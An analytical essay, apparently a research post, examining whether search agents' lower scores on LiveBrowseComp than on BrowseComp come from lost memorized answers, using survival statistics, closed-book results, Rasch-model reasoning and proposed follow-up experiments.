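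Comparable difficulty also requires similar solve times, but the times of failed attempts are censored. The log-rank test is the standard way to compare two sets of times without discarding those attempts. At each solve, the analyst counts the attempts still in progress on each benchmark, including those that later fail. If 60 of the 100 remaining attempts are on BrowseComp questions, the probability that the solve is on BrowseComp would be 0.6 if the benchmarks were equally hard. The test adds up these probabilities to get the expected number of BrowseComp solves and compares it with the actual number.

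To remove differences in ability, the analyst can do the count separately for each person's attempts and then add up the results.

The log-rank test works best when people solve questions from one benchmark faster throughout the search, and badly when one benchmark has more early solves and the other has more late ones. In the earlier example, two sets had equal solve rates of 30%, so 100 attempts on each would give 30 solves per set. If all the solves came in the first 20 minutes on the old set and in the last 20 minutes of the two hours on the new one, the expected number on the old set would be 27.3, about 0.7 standard errors below the actual 30. The test would find no significant difference (p ≈ 0.5), even though every solve on the old set was at least 80 minutes faster than any on the new set.

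The mean truncated at two hours does reveal the difference. If the solves average 10 minutes on the old set and 110 on the new one, the truncated means are 87 and 117 minutes:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 120 = 87

0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 120 = 117

The 90% interval for the 30-minute difference runs from about 22 to 38 minutes. Another option is to compare the share of questions solved within 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and claim equivalence only if the interval for the difference lies within the margin at all three times. In the example, the shares solved within 30 minutes are 30% and 0%.

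A log-rank test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that people solve two benchmarks at similar speeds, so that claim also needs a margin. The margin is often a limit on the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly solves occur among people who are still searching. A margin of 1.5 means that solves may come at most 1.5 times as fast on one benchmark as on the other. If people solve 30% of one benchmark within two hours and the ratio stays constant, this margin allows solve rates between about 21% and 41% on the other, roughly a ten-point margin. By Penn State's formula, with β/2 in place of β, a study with 80% power needs about 208 solves in total. At a 30% solve rate, that takes about 350 attempts per benchmark, close to the 360 needed to compare solve rates.

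The formula counts solves rather than attempts because failed attempts provide little information about speed. For the same reason, the time spent on unsolved questions is weak evidence in *LiveBrowseComp*'s comparison. People had to work on a question for at least two hours before giving up on either benchmark, so those times would look similar even if one benchmark were much harder. Times for solved questions are more informative, but 100 attempts per benchmark would yield only about 30 of them for each, and *LiveBrowseComp* gives no statistical test or confidence interval for how closely they match.

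## What human difficulty says about search agents

Search agents score much lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, although people solve nearly the same share of each (31% and 30%, from a study of unreported size). *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the lower scores to memory. Its explanation is that agents often guess a BrowseComp answer from what they learned in training and use the web mainly to confirm the guess, which fails for facts newer than their training data. The argument has four steps:

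1. People find the two benchmarks equally hard.
2. People's results don't depend on what a model has memorized.
3. Every other source of difficulty affects people and agents alike.
4. So agents score lower on LiveBrowseComp because memory no longer helps them.

The human study supports the claim of equal difficulty, and people clearly can't draw on a model's memory. But the conclusion in *LiveBrowseComp* also depends on the unstated assumption that everything else affects people and agents alike. Anything that makes recent questions harder only for agents would lower their scores without changing people's.

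### Answers without searching

To measure how much models already know, LiveBrowseComp tested six models without search tools on questions from four older benchmarks: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. Accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 scored highest on BrowseComp, at 44.5%. On LiveBrowseComp's own questions, every model scored below 2% without search.

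These scores are raised by counting a question as correct if any of four tries was right and by instructing models to make their best guess when unsure. A model with a 15% chance of being right on each try would be right at least once in four tries 48% of the time (1 − 0.85⁴), so 44.5% may overstate the share of questions MiniMax M2.5 can reliably answer from memory. But the same rules applied to LiveBrowseComp, where scores were still close to zero, so models can answer many BrowseComp questions from memory but almost no LiveBrowseComp questions.

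EvoBrowseComp, which also relies on recent facts, shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% of its English questions without tools and 46.2% with them.

### Search with the supporting documents removed

An agent may already know an answer that it finds by searching. To study how agents use their memory during a search, LiveBrowseComp uses BrowseComp-Plus, whose fixed collection marks the documents that support each answer. LiveBrowseComp removes those documents from the search index and leaves the irrelevant ones, along with some that look relevant but don't help. Agents can search as usual but can't find support for the correct answer.

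The six models in this test averaged 6.2% with search and 26.1% without it. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% without search to 8.0% with it. Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest score with search, at 2.3%, down from 25.5%. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when nothing confirms them.

Another, more favorable explanation is that the agents dropped guesses they couldn't support, as a careful researcher often would. The prompts encouraged this, because the default search prompt instructed agents to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation", while the closed-book prompt instructed them to commit to a best guess. The misleading documents left in the index gave the agents wrong answers to choose instead. An agent that trusted its memory would have stayed near 26%. The experiment shows that bad search results can lead agents to abandon correct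 answers, but it doesn't measure how much memory helps when the right documents are available.

The builders also traced where each search query came from. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page, and this share rose above 60% later in the search. When agents retrieved supporting evidence, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

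The second finding shows a clear weakness in the agents, but the first is hard to interpret without the same figure for people. For example, in LiveBrowseComp's question about the two film companies, a person who recognizes the budgeting method and searches for "zero-based budgeting" has also made a good query from memory.

### The drop in scores

The next table gives the scores that *LiveBrowseComp* reports with search tools, averaged over four tries per question.

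| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
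| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* reports a drop of 25–40 points, but the drops calculated from these scores range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6. Both DeepSeek models drop by less than 25 points.

If agents lost points because they could no longer recall answers, models with higher closed-book scores on BrowseComp should have lost more. The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax M2.5 has by far the highest closed-book score, but GLM 5.1 scored about half as high and lost slightly more points. Across the six models with published closed-book scores, the correlation between those scores and the points lost is about 0.3, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models.

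A rough calculation gives the most that recalled answers could explain. Let B be a model's BrowseComp score with search and C its closed-book score, both in percent. Suppose that with search the agent gets every question right that it could answer from memory in any of its four tries. Its score on the remaining questions is then

100 × (B − C) / (100 − C)

For Kimi-K2.5, this is 100 × (60.6 − 19.7) / (100 − 19.7), or 50.9%. If recalled answers explained the whole drop, this figure would roughly equal the model's LiveBrowseComp score.

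| Model | Closed-book | BrowseComp without remembered questions | LiveBrowseComp | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.6% | 28.0% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 50.2% | 38.3% | 11.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 49.5% | 31.7% | 17.8 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 47.9% | 28.5% | 19.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 20.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 58.3% | 33.9% | 24.4 |

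Recalled answers could account for the entire drop for MiniMax M2.5, but for the other five models they leave at least 12 to 24 points unexplained. (The closed-book scores come from BrowseComp-Plus, so the match with the full BrowseComp is approximate.)

Memory may still explain some of the rest by helping a model search. A model that can't name the answer may know which actors or companies are plausible and start with those. *LiveBrowseComp* counts this as dependence on memory too. But people also search better in fields they know, so an agent that uses its knowledge to choose good queries is still searching. The lower scores on recent topics may show that agents search worse when a topic is unfamiliar, which doesn't imply that they answered questions on older topics without searching.

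*LiveBrowseComp* also argues from the change in rankings. It reports that BrowseComp scores have a correlation of 0.53 with LiveBrowseComp scores and 0.79 with BrowseComp-ZH scores. The published scores give 0.58 for the first correlation, and the gap between the two correlations depends on one model, DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, the correlation with LiveBrowseComp rises to 0.81 and the one with BrowseComp-ZH falls to 0.74.

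DeepSeek v3.2's BrowseComp score may not be comparable with its LiveBrowseComp score. Wang and colleagues list the model at 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, and say they took those figures from developers' own reports. *LiveBrowseComp* gives the same two numbers, although it describes a single set-up for all models. If some of its scores on the older benchmarks come from developers, part of the drop could be due to differences in software or settings. This probably doesn't apply to every score, since its GLM 5.0 figures differ from the ones Wang and colleagues copied.

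### Difficulties that only agents face

The people in LiveBrowseComp's human study used ordinary web search. The agents searched through serper.dev and fetched pages through another service. They could process at most 256,000 tokens per question and then had to answer.

An agent's search service and settings can change its score a great deal, even when the questions are the same and so just as hard for people. Lee and colleagues ran two models on the same 100 K-BrowseComp questions with two search services, Perplexity and Exa. Switching from Perplexity to Exa lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 29% to 17% but raised K-EXAONE's from 12% to 15%. Wang and colleagues limited agents to 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions with high reasoning effort but 16.5% with maximum effort, because at maximum effort it exceeded the limit on about three quarters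 of the questions.

In *MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark of web questions that involve images, video and audio, people used extra time productively on harder questions, while agents gained little from it. Agents also fail to use some of the evidence they find. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the share of the supporting evidence that agents retrieved was 4.6 to 14.0 percentage points higher than the share of questions they answered correctly.

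These problems can explain the drop only if they are worse on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, since a poor search tool would lower both scores. They might be, because a page that is a few weeks old has had little time to attract links, so a search service may rank it low or not have indexed it yet. A person can get around this by opening a film database and sorting by release date, but that may be difficult for an agent that can only send queries and fetch pages.

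The other reason is the limit on how much text an agent can process. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents solved many BrowseComp questions in very few steps, but their searches on the new benchmark were usually longer. Longer searches are more likely to reach the limit and end in an early answer. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't report how often this happened on either benchmark.

Unlike a model's knowledge, people's knowledge has no training cutoff. Someone who follows new video games may recognize one that came out last month, while a model trained last year can't. People may therefore keep some of their background knowledge on LiveBrowseComp when agents lose theirs. But if people recognized more answers on BrowseComp, where the facts are older, equal solve rates would mean that LiveBrowseComp's answers are slightly easier to find, which would strengthen the case that harder searches didn't cause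 the drop.

### Questions on which people and models differ

K-BrowseComp's human test suggests that people and agents often fail on different questions. Lee and colleagues used 30 hand-written questions and 30 written by an AI agent, which they kept only if two other models failed them. One of four native Korean speakers made a single 30-minute attempt at each question.

| Questions | Solved by people | Solved by GPT-5.5 |
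|---|---|---|
| 30 hand-written | 1 | 15 |
| 30 machine-written and filtered by models | 8 | 11 |

People did better on the machine-written questions, which were selected to defeat models, than on the hand-written ones. If both sets were equally hard for people, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. GPT-5.5 did worse on the machine-written questions, and the difference is clearer on the full sets, where it scored 26.00% on those and 45.67% on the hand-written ones. The harder set for people therefore seems to be the easier one for GPT-5.5.

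One likely reason is that 59 of the 100 machine-written questions exploit models' difficulty with tables, lists and databases, which people can usually read without trouble once they find the page. But the human result comes from only one attempt per question. If the best of the four searchers happened to receive more of the machine-written questions, that could explain much of the gap. Lee and colleagues say the sample is too small for a precise ranking.

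The hand-written questions also show that a human screen can be a poor predictor of what is hard for a model. People failed on 29 of the 30, but GPT-5.5 solved at least 14 of those 29. A screen with one person and a 30-minute cutoff would have kept all 29.

HyperBrowseComp gives a more balanced comparison because people and the model did about equally well. Aji and colleagues report that people solved 15 of 30 questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 13, and both solved eight. If human and model successes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 6.5 questions (15 × 13 / 30), or 6.9 if calculated separately for each language, and an overlap of eight or more would occur about 23% of the time. The results are compatible with no relationship between human and model difficulty, but 30 questions are too few to rule out a moderate one.

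Different search tools could explain some of that disagreement. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) removed this difference by giving people and models the same search engine over 800 PDF documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, but people solved 54 that the model missed and missed 53 that it solved. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of models with similar accuracy agreed more, at about 0.43.

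Memory can't explain much of this, because models could guess only about 11% of the answers without the documents. People found the answer with their first query about half the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so about 12% of the time and caught up by searching more. People who failed where the model succeeded had usually misread the right page, but when only the model failed, it was as likely to have missed the right document as to have misread it.

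### Differential item functioning

Test designers say a question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, explains that researchers have to match the groups on ability before comparing them, because a gap in average scores may only mean that one group is better at the whole test. In the simplest form, which *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) calls uniform, the question is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability.

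The Rasch model can include this as an extra term. If D is a question's difficulty for people and δ is its extra difficulty for agents, the chance P that an agent of ability B solves it follows

ln(P / (1 − P)) = B − (D + δ)

If δ were the same for every question, agents would look less able. δ matters for LiveBrowseComp only if its average is higher there than on BrowseComp. A human study can show that the average D is the same on both benchmarks, but it can't measure δ.

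The 11 models' average score fell from 64.4% to 35.9%, a drop of about 1.2 units in log-odds. If people find the benchmarks equally hard and the other assumptions of the Rasch model hold, this drop equals the difference in average δ. Possible causes include lost memory and trouble finding recent pages.

Shifts of this size are common on individual questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how difficult questions were for AI models in English and in other languages. It found significant differential functioning in 48.3% of questions on MGSM, a set of math problems, and in 31.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The average shift was 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU, even though the questions were meant to be the same in every language.

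Most studies that compare human and model difficulty question by question find a real but loose relationship:

- *The Shared Word* (2026) gave Dutch word puzzles to people and models. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 that all three human judgments got wrong.
- *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. Of those rated easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents.
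- *FriendBench* (2026) asks people and models to judge how well two speakers know each other. The correlation between people's accuracy and the best model's, conversation by conversation, was −0.04 for text, 0.19 for audio and 0.45 for video. Averaging over many models gave a clearer relationship.
- *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that this varies widely between subjects and tests.

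### The best reply for human screening

People and agents can fail on quite different questions while their average scores still move together, so disagreement on individual questions doesn't by itself undermine a comparison of averages. Suppose δ varies randomly from question to question with a large standard deviation of 1.5 units. Most of this variation would cancel out over LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions and BrowseComp's 1,266, leaving the difference between the two averages with a standard error of about 0.09 units, or roughly two percentage points for a typical agent. To explain a drop of 28.6 points, a critic needs a reason why LiveBrowseComp's questions are systematically harder for agents.

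The human results also rule out the most obvious explanation, that the new questions are harder for everyone. Under the Rasch model, if general difficulty caused the whole drop of 1.2 units, people's solve rate would have fallen from 30% to about 12%, but they solved 31%. Even a true fall to 20% that the human study missed would explain a drop of only about 13 points for the average agent. The same reasoning rules out faulty questions and confusing wording as explanations, if they affect people and agents equally. Testing only models couldn't distinguish any of these problems from a weakness in the models.

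Of the remaining causes, memory has the most direct evidence. Closed-book scores, which don't depend on the human study, fell from at least 20% to under 2%. The quick solves common on BrowseComp also largely disappeared, as we would expect if agents had been confirming answers they already suspected.

A study of French trivia supports the idea that familiarity with a topic affects models more than it affects people. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers answered questions on the topics that were hardest for models. Their accuracy declined gradually from the beginner questions to the expert ones, while the models scored close to chance at every level. If search agents behave similarly, an unfamiliar topic could sharply lower their accuracy even when people find the question no harder than usual.

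The human comparison therefore makes it likely that the drop has a cause specific to agents, and the closed-book results make memory a strong candidate for a large part of it. These results don't show how much of the drop comes from memory rather than from search tools, text limits or the age of the pages.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would compare an agent's results on the same questions with and without help from memory. This is possible with BrowseComp-Plus because its documents are fixed. Researchers could replace the names of people, places and works with invented ones, using the same replacements in the questions, answers and documents. An agent could then no longer recall the answer or recognize likely candidates, but the route through the documents would stay the same. A few people should try both versions to confirm that the changes didn't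 make the questions harder to follow.

Another experiment would separate the effect of a model's memory from the effect of the pages' age. The databases behind LiveBrowseComp also hold records of older films, earthquakes and software flaws. The same writers could use those records to write questions that pass the same human screen, keeping only the ones that models can't answer without searching. These questions would be as unfamiliar to models as LiveBrowseComp's, but the pages needed to answer them would have been online for years.

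A builder could test the search tools by having people answer questions from both benchmarks through the agents' interface, with the same ten results per query and the same page text. The builder could test reading and reasoning by giving agents the supporting pages for questions from both sets. *RECON* (2026) made a similar comparison by giving people and models the same packets of documents for 60 questions. The majority answer from three people was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for GPT-5.1 and 41.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

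| Experiment | Result that would point to memory | Result that would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names in BrowseComp-Plus | Agents' scores fall sharply | Scores barely change |
| Old facts that models don't know | Scores as low as on LiveBrowseComp | Scores close to BrowseComp's, which suggests that recent pages are harder for agents to find |
| People use the agents' search tools | People still solve equal shares of both sets | People do worse on LiveBrowseComp |
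| Agents receive the supporting pages | Agents do equally well on both sets | Agents do worse on LiveBrowseComp, which suggests trouble with reading or reasoning |

The last two experiments can only rule out rival explanations, so a result in the middle column would support the memory explanation less strongly there than in the first two experiments.

As it ages, LiveBrowseComp could also become a natural experiment on how memory affects scores. Its facts date from early 2026, so later models will have seen some of them in training. Researchers could test older and newer models on LiveBrowseComp, using a saved copy of its pages, and on a fresh set of questions that neither has seen. If memory matters, the newer models' lead should be larger on LiveBrowseComp than on the fresh set, especially on questions they can now answer without searching.

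The easiest first step would be for LiveBrowseComp to publish results it already has, namely each model's closed-book and search results for every BrowseComp question and how often the model's searches hit the text limit on each benchmark. That would replace the rough calculation above with each agent's actual score on the questions it couldn't answer from memory.
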